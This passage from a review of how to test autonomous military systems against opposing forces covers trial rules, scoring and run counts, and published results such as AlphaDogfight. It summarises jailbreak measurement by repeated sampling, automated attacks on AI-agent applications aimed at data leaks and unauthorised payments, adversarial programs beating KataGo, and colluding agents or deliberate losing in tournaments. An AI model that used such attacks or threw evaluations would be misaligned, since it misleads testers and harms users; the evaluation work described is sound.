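| The two missions: long-range strike at 5 to 20 kilometres, and close-quarters attack within two | The full scope of the scenarios |
| That they would face jamming and loss of satellite navigation | The detailed conditions in each scenario |
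| The categories of evaluation, including performance, operators' opinions and supply chain | The scoring method and calculations |
| Fixed prices and the projected order for each rank | |

This is close to disclosing the threat envelope while withholding the plan. Keeping the scoring method secret is harder to justify, because an opponent gains nothing from knowing how the criteria are weighted. Companies learned that performance under interference would be "paramount", but they could not calculate whether to spend their last month on a stronger radio or a lighter pack.

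In June, before the second Gauntlet, the companies' own pilots flew in a qualifying event. Each company that qualified had to deliver 120 drones, which only military operators were to fly in the final event. The companies would have about three days to train the operators and should not expect to speak to them during a mission. These rules kept a company from relying on its best engineer to make up for a drone that an ordinary soldier could not fly.

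One rule could have undermined equal conditions. A company that passed all the required tests could ask for a "demo lane", a separate session to show abilities that the standard tests did not cover, and the evaluators could take the result into account. This is a sensible way to discover useful inventions, but it could have given companies credit for tests that their rivals never took. Reporting these demonstrations separately from the ranking would be fairer.

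The latest Gauntlet took place in late summer at Fort Carson, Colorado. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, an average of about 81 sorties per type, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. All 11 long-range drones reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometres. Perennial Autonomy won the long-range ranking and Neros the close-quarters one.

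Skycutter fell to fourth at long range and missed the top five at close quarters. Swarm Defense Technologies and XTEND Reality, which had won no orders in the first Gauntlet, both placed in the second. The missions, the training and the drones had changed along with the jamming, so the new rankings can't be attributed to jamming alone. Jamming should have helped Skycutter if it again relied on a cable. The results show that it would be risky to treat either ranking as a general measure of quality.

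The announced results also do not describe the jamming or show whether every drone faced the same amount. Perennial said in a press release that its drones had succeeded under "heavily contested conditions", but that is the winner's own description.

Task Force 401, which was due to run the red team, also had a separate relationship with Perennial. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had awarded the company a $500 million counter-drone contract through the task force earlier in the year. There is no evidence that the task force favoured Perennial. But a fair result can look suspicious when the opposing force does business with one competitor, so the force should disclose the connection and publish, at least in summary, how hard it attacked each drone.

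Small errors in the ranking could cost a company millions of dollars in sales. The call for entries projected an order of 8,000 drones for first place in each mission, falling by 1,000 a place to 4,000 for fifth. At $4,500 for each long-range drone, dropping from first to second would cost a company $4.5 million, and dropping from fifth to sixth would cost it $18 million. The test authority should therefore put most of its effort into separating fifth place from sixth.

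Companies' public complaints were mainly about orders and equipment rather than fairness. At an industry session described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, they asked why so few would receive orders, and raised problems with batteries, control stations and the supply of fibre-optic cable. One concern, access to test ranges, did bear on fairness. Jamming can disturb civilian radio, so ranges need permission from the aviation and communications regulators, and getting it is slow. A company with good access to a range can therefore practise against realistic jamming while its rivals cannot. In the third phase, the Pentagon plans to provide a shared test environment with interference that companies can't reproduce on their own.

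Unsuccessful companies could also learn little about why they had lost, because the call for entries ruled out debriefings. They can enter later phases, but without a detailed explanation they may fix the wrong fault. For the third Gauntlet, the organisers have set up a separate entry route for eligible winners of the second, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the official page for applicants. A shorter route is reasonable for companies that have already succeeded in one Gauntlet, as long as everyone faces the same final event.

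### Published rules and appeals

DARPA's Triage Challenge is a better model for publishing rules. Teams send drones and ground robots into a simulated disaster to find casualties, played by actors and mannequins, and assess their injuries. The challenge has no opposing force, but its organizers also need to surprise several teams equally.

In its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), DARPA promised a draft of the rules nine months before the November 2026 final and a finished version at least three months before it. The finished version is dated 1 August, just over three months ahead, and marks significant changes in blue so that no team misses them. Teams could practise on similar scenes at a workshop in March. All teams get the same scenario in the final, but beforehand they know only its general type, such as a battlefield or a building collapsed by an earthquake.

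Unlike the Gauntlet organisers, DARPA published its scoring weights, which do not reveal where the casualties are. In the part of the contest where robots work with human medics, finding casualties quickly and assessing them quickly count for 25 per cent each, treating the severely injured for 20 per cent, and two measures of evacuation for 15 per cent each. Robots that operate autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the time earn a 15-point bonus.

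The rules also limit what people can pass on during a run. For most of the contest, the staff who launch the robots work away from the team's control tent and speak over radios that officials can monitor. Describing the course or the casualties over the radio disqualifies the run. In an opposing-force trial, the same precautions would stop a crew member near the course from warning the operators about a decoy.

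Teams may get another attempt if weather or another outside cause stops a run. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can fill in a dispute card. A team has eight hours after receiving a score to challenge it, except on the last day, when it has one hour after the run. It has one hour after a run to raise any other complaint. Short deadlines keep the contest moving and stop teams from waiting to see the final ranking before deciding which runs to dispute.

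Some inequality remains. DARPA-funded teams can seek approval to collect their own data from human subjects, but self-funded teams may use only the data and collection opportunities that DARPA provides, because the agency cannot supervise their research. DARPA partly makes up for this by reserving two prizes for self-funded teams.

The appeals process is the weakest part of the system. The Chief Judge has the final say over the rules and scores and also decides every dispute, so a team may be appealing to the person who made the decision. An opposing-force trial with a large order at stake needs a reviewer from outside the control cell.

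That reviewer must also be able to see the attack plan, since many disputes will be about whether an attack broke the rules. If a contractor complains that the jamming exceeded the disclosed limit, the reviewer can check the power records the same day and order another run if the contractor is right. The reviewer should give the full reasons only after the last run, because an earlier explanation could tell the contractor what to expect in the remaining runs. A rerun also needs care when the opponent adapts, because the attackers have seen the vehicle one more time. A reserve attack of similar difficulty would be fairer than repeating the original.

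### Play-offs between rivals

DARPA plans several play-offs in DICE, in which the contractors supply the opposition themselves. The opposition may still be unequal, because each contractor faces a different set of opponents, determined by the draw.

Suppose contractor A always beats contractor B, and both always beat C and D. In a knockout with a random draw, A meets B in the first round one time in three. B then goes out, and C or D finishes second. If the runner-up gets a contract, the buyer has a one in three chance of giving it to the wrong company. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the draw can also decide the winner.

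Organisers can seed a knockout to keep strong systems from meeting early, but they need reliable earlier results to do so. They can also have every system play every other. With n systems, that takes n(n − 1)/2 matches, compared with n − 1 in a knockout, so 12 systems need 66 matches instead of 11. Playing every match is usually practical in a simulator but seldom on a range.

A full schedule also gives teams reasons to lose on purpose. A team that has already qualified may prefer second place in its group if that leads to an easier opponent. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs for trying to lose matches to get a better draw. A contractor could do the same less visibly by entering a cautious version of its software and claiming that it was experimenting.

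Collusion between software agents may be even harder to notice. In a 2004 tournament based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by a set sequence of opening moves. Some then accepted low scores so that others could collect the maximum, and Southampton's programs took the top three places. Because they won by colluding, their scores were little guide to how any of them would have done alone.

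Limiting each company to one entry would have prevented that form of collusion, but two companies can also make a deal, especially if one expects to become the other's subcontractor. Organisers can hide opponents' identities, require teams to submit their software before the draw, and compare how a system plays against different rivals. If an agent that normally defends well loses badly to one opponent, someone should read the logs. The loss may only mean that the opponent found a real weakness, so the organisers should repeat the match with the names hidden.

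The strongest safeguard is to add opponents with no stake in the ranking. If every system also plays the same few agents from an independent opposing force, a favourable draw or a private deal between contractors can affect only part of its score. An army should probably give those matches more weight than the play-offs, since contractors competing for a contract may not behave as an enemy would.

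## Scoring the runs and deciding how many are needed

After a trial, the testers have to compute a few numbers from logs of where each vehicle went, when it arrived and what the opposing force did to it. They should choose these measures before the first run, because afterwards somebody can find a measure that makes nearly any vehicle look good.

### The main measures

The most direct measure is mission success under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the system does its job within the stated limits. If the ammunition vehicle arrives within 45 minutes on 12 of 20 attacked runs, it scores 60 per cent. Scores for separate parts of the job are a poor substitute, because a vehicle could get past nearly every decoy and still rarely arrive. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI that acts in the physical world, calculates that a machine with a 98 per cent chance of completing each of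 50 independent steps will finish the whole sequence only about 36 per cent of the time.

Testers measure the enemy's effect by dividing performance under attack by undisturbed performance. A vehicle that averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 15 under attack has a ratio of 0.75. But a poor system can still have a high ratio. Suppose vehicle A completes 95 per cent of its missions undisturbed and 76 per cent under attack, while vehicle B completes 60 and 54 per cent. B has the better ratio, 0.9 against 0.8, but A delivers the ammunition far more often. Buyers therefore need both performance figures as well as the ratio.

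*CyRes* (2020), a paper on connected and autonomous vehicles, divides an incident into time to failure and time to recovery. Time to failure runs from the start of the incident until performance drops below the minimum acceptable level, and time to recovery runs from then until performance is acceptable again. If the vehicle begins to slow at minute 8, falls below an agreed minimum of 10 kilometres an hour at minute 9 and regains that speed at minute 15, its time to failure is one minute and its time to recovery is six.

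Testers should not drop runs that end before the vehicle recovers. If they did, the average recovery time would cover only the quick recoveries, and a vehicle that never recovered from the worst attacks would look resilient. *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) deals with a similar problem in military vehicles that keep watch with their engines off. If a vehicle aborts its mission, all the power it would have needed for the remaining time counts as undelivered, so aborting early does not improve its score. If no alarm sounds during an attack, the time to detection counts as infinite.

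In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) followed an attack from start to finish. Working mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, they linked a simulated light military vehicle to a Toyota test kit containing real vehicle controllers. Their simulated attack kept the engine's cooling fan running, which cut the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter. A simulated defence detected the abnormal engine temperature and reinstalled the fan controller's software. While the attack was having an effect, the vehicle lost 10.76 per cent of its fuel efficiency in one run and 11.42 per cent in another with a later attack.

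Researchers often average performance over the whole mission to get a single resilience score, but this hides how the system failed. A vehicle that drives at three-quarters of its normal speed for 40 minutes covers the same distance as one that stops for ten minutes and drives at normal speed for thirty. Both score 0.75, but the second vehicle was a stationary target for ten minutes. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) notes that Alexander Kott, one of Ellis's co-authors, called such a generic definition insufficient in earlier work with Igor Linkov. A buyer should ask for the longest stop as well as the average.

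Alongside each of these figures, testers should report how much effort the opponent spent, including time and money spent on failed attacks, since an enemy would have to spend that too.

### SABER's effectiveness score

For SABER's two exercises, DARPA combines damage and effort in one number, the AI Red Team Effectiveness Metric:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. It is 1 if the attack has no effect and 0 if the system achieves nothing.
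- T is the time the red team takes to generate and deliver the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- C is the cost of generating and delivering the attack, scaled the same way.
- θP, θT and θC are weights that set how much each quantity counts.

DARPA planned to set the scaling of T and C after the baseline runs, and it may weight the ground and drone exercises differently. The three quantities are in the denominator, so the score rises when any of them falls.

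Suppose each weight is one-third. An attack leaves the vehicle with 90 per cent of its normal speed, so P = 0.9, and T and C are both 0.5. The score is 1 / ((0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3) = 3 / 1.9, or about 1.58. DARPA's target of a 40 per cent increase by month 9 would then require a score of 2.21. The red team can reach each target by doing more damage or by spending less:

| Target | P needed if T + C stays at 1.0 | T + C needed if P stays at 0.9 |
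|---|---|---|
| Month 3: 10 per cent increase | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Month 6: 20 per cent increase | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Month 9: 40 per cent increase | 0.36 | 0.46 |

In the middle column, the vehicle ends up driving at little more than a third of its normal speed. In the right-hand column, it drives exactly as well in month 9 as in month 1, but the attackers have become quicker and cheaper. Because DARPA counts research costs, even a fall in the price of cloud computing could raise the score.

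With equal weights, the formula can favour doing nothing. Leaving the vehicle alone takes no time and costs nothing, so P = 1, T = C = 0 and the score is 3. An attack that stops the vehicle completely but takes the maximum time and money has P = 0 and T = C = 1, and scores only 1.5. Weighting damage more heavily solves this. If θP is 0.8 and the other two weights are 0.1, doing nothing scores 1.25 and the expensive attack scores 5. DARPA's call does not specify the weights, so the equal ones here are only an illustration.

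ARTE measures the red team's performance, not the system's robustness. A vehicle that loses half its speed to an attack with T = C = 0.7 gives the same score of 1.58 as the vehicle in the example, which lost only a tenth. DARPA acknowledges in the call that the score "more directly measures the performance of" the government attack team. That is reasonable for a programme meant to build a red team, but anyone assessing the vehicle needs P, T and C separately.

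Even P can be quite uncertain, because it is a ratio of two averages. Suppose a vehicle's speed typically varies by a fifth from run to run, and the testers make five runs with the attack and five without. If the true P is 0.9, the measured value could easily fall between 0.7 and 1.1. The testers could then credit the attackers with an improvement that was due to chance.

### How many runs are enough

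Suppose the vehicle completes eight of ten attacked runs. Its true success rate, the share it would complete in a very long series under the same conditions, could plausibly be from 44 to 97 per cent.

That range is a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, the interval contains every value of the true rate that a standard statistical test would not reject given the result. If the true rate were 44 per cent, the vehicle would complete eight or more runs out of ten only about 2.5 per cent of the time. If the true rate were slightly above 97 per cent, completing eight or fewer would be just as rare.

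For 8 successes in 10 runs, the familiar margin of error, which uses a bell-curve approximation, gives 55 to 105 per cent, although a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Another common method, Wilson's, gives 49 to 94 per cent, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). The exact interval is often wider than necessary, but for a military vehicle that is probably better than one that is too narrow. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the exact interval narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent.

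A buyer may instead want 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle fails on fewer than 5 per cent of runs. A vehicle that failed on exactly 5 per cent would complete n runs without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59, so the buyer needs 59 runs without a failure. If the vehicle fails once, the requirement rises to 93 runs. *Physical AI* puts the upper limit on the failure rate after 20 runs without a failure at about 14 per cent.

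Comparing two vehicles takes more runs. Let p₁ and p₂ be their true success rates and p̄ the average of the two. The number of runs each vehicle needs is roughly

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good vehicles to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 60 and 80 per cent, n = (1.27 + 0.53)² / 0.2², or about 82 runs per vehicle. For rates of 60 and 70 per cent, the slightly simpler formula in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives about 354 runs per vehicle, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

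*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, recommends at least 100 runs per task to distinguish systems less than ten points apart. That is a useful minimum for estimating one system's success rate to within about ten points. But if two systems have success rates of 60 and 70 per cent, testers who run each one 100 times would detect the difference only about one time in three.

Few field trials can complete this many runs. If a run and its reset take 75 minutes, a range can fit six into a working day and 42 into a seven-day week, and some of those must be free of attacks for comparison. The second Drone Dominance Gauntlet averaged about 81 sorties for each type of drone. If all the sorties had been independent runs of the same mission, that would have been just enough to tell a rate of 60 per cent from one of 80 per cent. Even then, it would not have been enough to separate drones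 ranked next to each other.

The US manual on operational testing of AI, DoD (2024), calls for "robust statistical analysis" but sets no minimum number of runs. That is defensible because the right number depends on the decision the tests inform, but it also allows a programme short of money to do only ten runs.

Testers can learn more from each run by measuring speed, as SABER does, as well as success. If speeds typically vary by about four kilometres an hour between runs, roughly a dozen runs with the attack and a dozen without are enough to detect a drop from 20 to 15 kilometres an hour.

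Matching the runs also reduces the number needed. Two vehicles can take the same course within an hour of each other, in the same light and under the same scripted attack. The testers then compare them using only the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which reviews how researchers test robot hands, calculates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish systems whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points. That figure applies to vehicles whose results differ in about 30 per cent of pairs. If matching had no effect, results would differ in 44 per cent, and the testers would need about 84 pairs.

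A buyer who has to choose one vehicle anyway may accept weaker evidence. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one robot control program succeeded on 15 of 18 attempts (83 per cent) and another on 11 of 17 (65 per cent). Despite that gap, there was still an 11 per cent chance that the second program was better. A buyer might reasonably take that risk when both vehicles cost the same, but the result would be a poor basis for paying twice as much for the apparent winner.

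### Repeated attempts and opponents that learn

Extra attempts help attackers, as they did in the agent-hijacking tests. If each attempt independently works with probability p, at least one of K attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works one time in a hundred is 98 per cent likely to succeed at least once in 392 attempts.

The number 392 comes from a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined the study in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The study had reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for an older one, but the new method picked the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older method got one response. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone by putting plain requests to Llama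 2, a chatbot model from 2023, up to 50 times each with its randomness turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. A vehicle's score should therefore always appear with the number of attempts the attackers got in each run.

The sample sizes above also assume independent runs, meaning that the result of one run has no bearing on the next. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact interval to AI control software, meets this condition by resetting the simulator to a fresh random state before every run. On a range, twenty runs on the same day share the same weather, crew and worn tyres. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* estimates the loss of information with a correction for runs that come in groups:

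effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each session and ρ measures how alike the runs in a session are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.1, 300 runs in 15 sessions of 20 give only as much information as about 103 independent runs. By the same formula, 60 runs without a failure over three days are equivalent to about 21 independent runs. They rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent, not the 5 per cent a buyer would get by treating all 60 as independent. Spreading the runs over more days would help more than adding runs to the same three.

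An adaptive opponent creates a worse problem, because the rate changes while the testers are trying to measure it. Suppose the attackers stop the vehicle on one of the first 20 runs, four of the next 20 and 12 of the last 20. That is 17 of 60 runs, or 28 per cent, and the usual calculation gives an interval of about 19 to 41 per cent. But the attackers stopped 60 per cent of the last 20 runs. The interval describes a mixture of inexperienced and experienced attackers that the vehicle will never meet again, and it excludes the 60 per cent rate, which matters most to a soldier who has to use the vehicle next month.

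The formulas apply again once the testers repeat the best attack as a script, but the result holds only for that attack. To estimate how the vehicle would fare against a new team that was free to learn, the testers have to count each team's whole campaign as a single observation. If five separate teams each have a week and none finds a way to stop the vehicle, the sample size is five, even if the teams made 200 runs between them. The testers can then be 95 per cent confident only that a sixth team of the same kind would have less than a 45 per cent chance of stopping it.

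### Averages, Elo ratings and the worst case

Average scores can also mislead when systems compete against each other. Suppose system A beats system B in 80 per cent of their matches, B beats C in 80 per cent, and C beats A in 80 per cent. If every pair meets equally often, each system wins half its matches, so all three look equally good even though one system is strongly favoured in every pairing.

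Many tournaments use Elo ratings, developed for chess, which move points from the loser to the winner after each match and move more after an upset. The difference between two ratings predicts the result, so a side with a lead of 241 points is expected to win 80 per cent of the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a full schedule leaves all three with about the same rating, and Elo wrongly predicts a 50 per cent chance for each side in every match. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) traces this failure to Elo's averaging, which removes any circular pattern in the results.

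The ratings can get worse if the organisers save money by skipping a pairing. Without matches between A and C, A ends up 241 points above B, and B 241 above C. The 482-point gap implies that A would beat C 94 per cent of the time, but C usually wins. If the organisers skip A against B instead, B comes first and A comes last. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved more generally that when the systems' strengths do not fit on a single scale, the final ratings can depend on who plays whom, however many matches they play.

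*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that near-copies also distort the ratings. If a second contractor enters a system almost identical to B, A has two opponents it usually beats. A's average rises from 50 to 60 per cent and C's falls to 40, though neither system has changed.

Circles like this occur in practice. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites the computer games StarCraft II and Dota 2 as examples, but also finds that many groups of players can be put in a consistent order. Testers should therefore check the full table of results before they abandon ratings. If the table has no circles and every pair has met, a rating is a useful summary.

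Worst-case scoring takes each system's lowest result in place of its average. Suppose a fourth system, D, wins 45 per cent of its matches against each of the others:

| System | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80 | 20 | 55 | 52 | 20 |
| B | 20 | – | 80 | 55 | 52 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 20 | – | 55 | 52 | 20 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 | – | 45 | 45 |

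D has the lowest average but by far the best worst case. An army whose enemy can study its system and choose what to send against it should prefer D. If the enemy has only one kind of system, the army should ignore the average and the worst case and buy whichever system does best against it.

Tests of software agents show a similar gap between average and worst case. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran four automated attack services against ten applications built on AI agents, in 46 scenarios such as leaking a customer's data or making an unauthorised payment. Each service attacked each scenario three times and succeeded on between 21 and 25 per cent of its runs, but at least one service succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios (39 per cent). In four of those 18, only one of the twelve runs succeeded, so a tester using a single service or fewer repetitions could easily have missed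 them. The order of the top two services also changed between repetitions, so the ranking of attackers is about as unreliable as a ranking of defenders based on three runs each.

Luck distorts worst-case scores more than it distorts averages. Suppose a vehicle completes 70 per cent of its missions under each of ten attacks, and the testers try each attack ten times. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 47 per cent. Repeating the apparent worst attack and scoring only the new runs corrects for this. The worst case also depends heavily on which attacks are on the list, since one far-fetched attack can give a good vehicle a low score. It makes sense to report the average, the worst case and the full table, and to let the buyer decide which attacks an enemy would use.

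### Finding the cause of a failure

Vehicles also break down, get stuck in mud and lose their way when no one is attacking them. If a vehicle fails on 10 per cent of runs without an attack and 40 per cent with one, the attack probably accounts for about three-quarters of the failures in the attacked runs. This calculation does not identify which individual failures the attack caused. It also requires comparable runs without attacks, made on the same days as the attacked runs, with the two types in random order. If all the runs without attacks took place on a dry day and all the attacked runs on a wet one, testers could not tell whether the attacks or the rain caused the additional failures.

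*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) used matched runs to test the effect of putting a mirror in a robot's workspace. The researchers tested each control program on the same five layouts with and without the mirror, usually three times per layout. They also ran separate control runs and recorded contact between the robot and the mirror, which helps distinguish a robot misled by a reflection from one that bumped into the mirror. A vehicle trial can use a similar control. If a vehicle brakes when there is a printed pattern beside the road, testers should put up a blank board of the same size, and if the vehicle brakes for that too, the pattern is not the cause.

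Testers should next check whether the attack reached the system. The opposing force should log when each attack began and ended, on a clock synchronised with the vehicle's, and the vehicle should record what its sensors received. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods, which in practice means recording what the system perceived and decided as well as what it did. Engineers can use this record to see whether the software mistook a decoy for a wall, or recognised the decoy and stopped for another reason. They can also replay the sensor data with the decoy edited out and see whether the software still outputs a stop command.

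Timing alone does not reliably show whether an attack caused a failure. In the army laboratory's simulation, the fan was affected about 24 seconds after the attack in one run and 50 seconds after it in the other. Attacks can also look like breakdowns, and a mechanic who found the fan stuck on would probably blame a faulty switch. Testers should therefore inspect a broken part's software before they classify the failure as mechanical. If they suspect an attack, they can reset the part, repeat the run with and without the attack, and see whether the fault returns.

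Successes need checking as well. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated robot tasks registered as complete after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a robot that did nothing would have scored 2.5 per cent. The researchers excluded those five tasks and watched a recording of every remaining success.

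Human umpires and automated judges also make mistakes, and may make different ones for different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each lose to attackers half the time. A judge that is right in 80 per cent of cases for both systems could still report attack success rates of 46 and 60 per cent, because it misses more successful attacks on one and raises more false alarms about the other. In a field trial, the people who decide whether a run failed should not know whether it included an attack or, where possible, which contractor built the vehicle. Testers can have a second umpire score a sample of the runs and check how often the two agree.

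The control cell should write down before the trial what makes a run invalid, such as a power cut at the range. Otherwise it may be tempted to explain away failures one at a time. If a vehicle fails on eight of 20 attacked runs and the cell later drops four of those failures as breakdowns, the success rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent without any change in the vehicle. Zhou and colleagues restored each application to a saved state before every attempt, checked the outcome independently of the attack service's report, and disclosed that they had excluded eight invalid attempts and two incomplete ones. Test authorities should publish the same kind of count, with the success rate before and after the exclusions.

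Evaluators should score runs on which an attack never reached the vehicle separately from those on which it did. Suppose the opposing force tries to jam the vehicle on 20 runs, but its equipment works on only eight. The vehicle fails on six of those eight and completes the other 14 missions. Its overall completion rate is 70 per cent, which is a fair estimate if the enemy's jammers are equally unreliable. A buyer who expects the enemy to have better equipment should instead use the 25 per cent completion rate from the eight runs on which the jamming worked.

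## What published trials have found

Test authorities seldom publish both the design of an opposing-force trial and its results. The rankings from the Drone Dominance Gauntlets are public, but there is no public description of the jamming, and SABER has no public results yet. Six other tests provide more evidence of how autonomous systems cope with an opponent, but in several of them the developers knew their opponents well or the opponents were much weaker than a real enemy.

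### AI pilots against software and a human

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials tested whether software could learn close-range air combat at all. Eight teams took part, including a university research institute and Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, supplied the first opponents and evaluated the teams' AI pilots.

In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues describe four grades of opponent. The simplest flew straight at a fixed speed. The next changed height and speed slightly at set times. The third, which APL compared to a novice pilot, recognised the state of the fight and picked a scripted response, such as slowing sharply so that a pursuer would overshoot. The strongest learned by trial and error against a varied pool of its own earlier versions, which kept it from learning to beat only one opponent. When a new version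 won often enough, APL added it to the pool and continued training.

APL gave these opponents to the teams before the first contest in November 2019 and kept updating them, so the teams could train against the enemy they were about to face instead of one whose attack plan was withheld. The teams also fought one another in a practice round in May 2020. By the finals in August, the only things they could not have seen were their rivals' latest changes and how the human pilot would fly.

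In the semi-finals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2 over 20 fights. Heron Systems, a newcomer to defence work, beat Aurora Flight Sciences' team 17 to 2. In the final, Heron beat Lockheed 16 to 4. Heron's AI pilot then won all five fights against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew with a virtual-reality headset.

In the earlier contests, the leading AI pilots were flying recognisable fighter manoeuvres after only four months. But those contests pitted software against software, so the 5–0 result against a human was new evidence. The sample was very small, however. An AI pilot only as good as the human would win all five fights about 3 per cent of the time, and the exact 95 per cent interval for the true win rate runs from 48 to 100 per cent. The result also concerns a single pilot, who may have been learning. He lost the first four fights quickly, then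 flew more aggressively in the fifth and lasted longer. Fifty fights would have shown whether he could find a weakness in the AI pilot.

The simulator also helped the AI by giving it the exact positions and movements of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. APL tried to give the human pilot matching information, but he had to read it from a display. Heron's AI pilot won mainly with very accurate gun attacks as the aircraft approached each other, which depend on knowing the other aircraft's precise position.

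### What live flights have added

DARPA next put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a human safety pilot on board. After the first flights in December 2022, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights and fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16.

Officials withheld the test's win–loss figures for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense. Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, told reporters that asking who won missed much of what the test had achieved. He said its purpose was to show that DARPA could test AI safely in air combat, Defense One (2024) reported.

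A total score for the 21 flights might have been hard to interpret, because it would have combined results from many different versions of the system. Engineers sometimes loaded new AI software while the jet was in the air, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Edwards Air Force Base counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Such changes are normal in developmental testing, but they mean the flights did not produce a success rate for the version that an air force might buy.

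AI-enabled systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026). In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI pilot was controlling a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A human on board can take back control with a switch.

*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the X-62A has also made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor to find its targets. This is important progress because the AI no longer depends on a simulator for the other aircraft's position. But the number of intercepts doesn't show how hard the targets tried to escape, and DARPA still sees "many hard questions" about how AI will perform in the confusion of combat. The flights have confirmed that an AI pilot can fight in a real aircraft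 without endangering it, but the 5–0 result in simulation remains the only published score against a human.

### A superhuman Go program and its attackers

Programs that play the board game Go are much easier to test than air combat systems because the rules never change, a computer can play thousands of games, and everyone agrees who won. KataGo, a free Go program that learned mostly by playing itself, was far stronger than the best human players by every ordinary measure.

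Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go-playing AI. The program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

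The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the world's best humans. It wins by leading KataGo into blunders that a competent human would avoid. KataGo's high rating accurately reflected its play against normal opponents but did not reveal this weakness.

The attacking program found its strategy through unlimited practice against a frozen copy of KataGo, but the strategy also works without that advantage. Human experts can learn it and consistently beat superhuman programs without computer help during the game. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games this way. The attacking program also beat other superhuman Go programs it had never practised against, although it won only a small share of those games.

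Researchers then tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- extra training on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack;
- repeated rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and the defender trained against it;
- a different type of neural network.

Some of these defences stopped the attacks that researchers already knew, but none withstood the new attackers that the team trained against each defended program. The new attackers won 91 per cent of games against the first defence, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most of the new attacks belonged to the same broad family as the original one.

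A tester who tried only the old attack would have declared some of these programs repaired. Go is therefore probably the clearest published demonstration of why an opposing force needs to search for new attacks after a fix. The result is also discouraging because Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go as a favourable case, since the task is unusually narrow and AI systems are unusually far ahead of humans at it.

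The result does not transfer directly to a vehicle on a test range. A Go attacker can play as many games as its computing power allows, but a team attacking a vehicle may get only 40 runs and could miss an equally serious weakness. An enemy who captured a vehicle and practised on it for a year would be much closer to the Go attacker's position.

### Eight Marines and a detection robot

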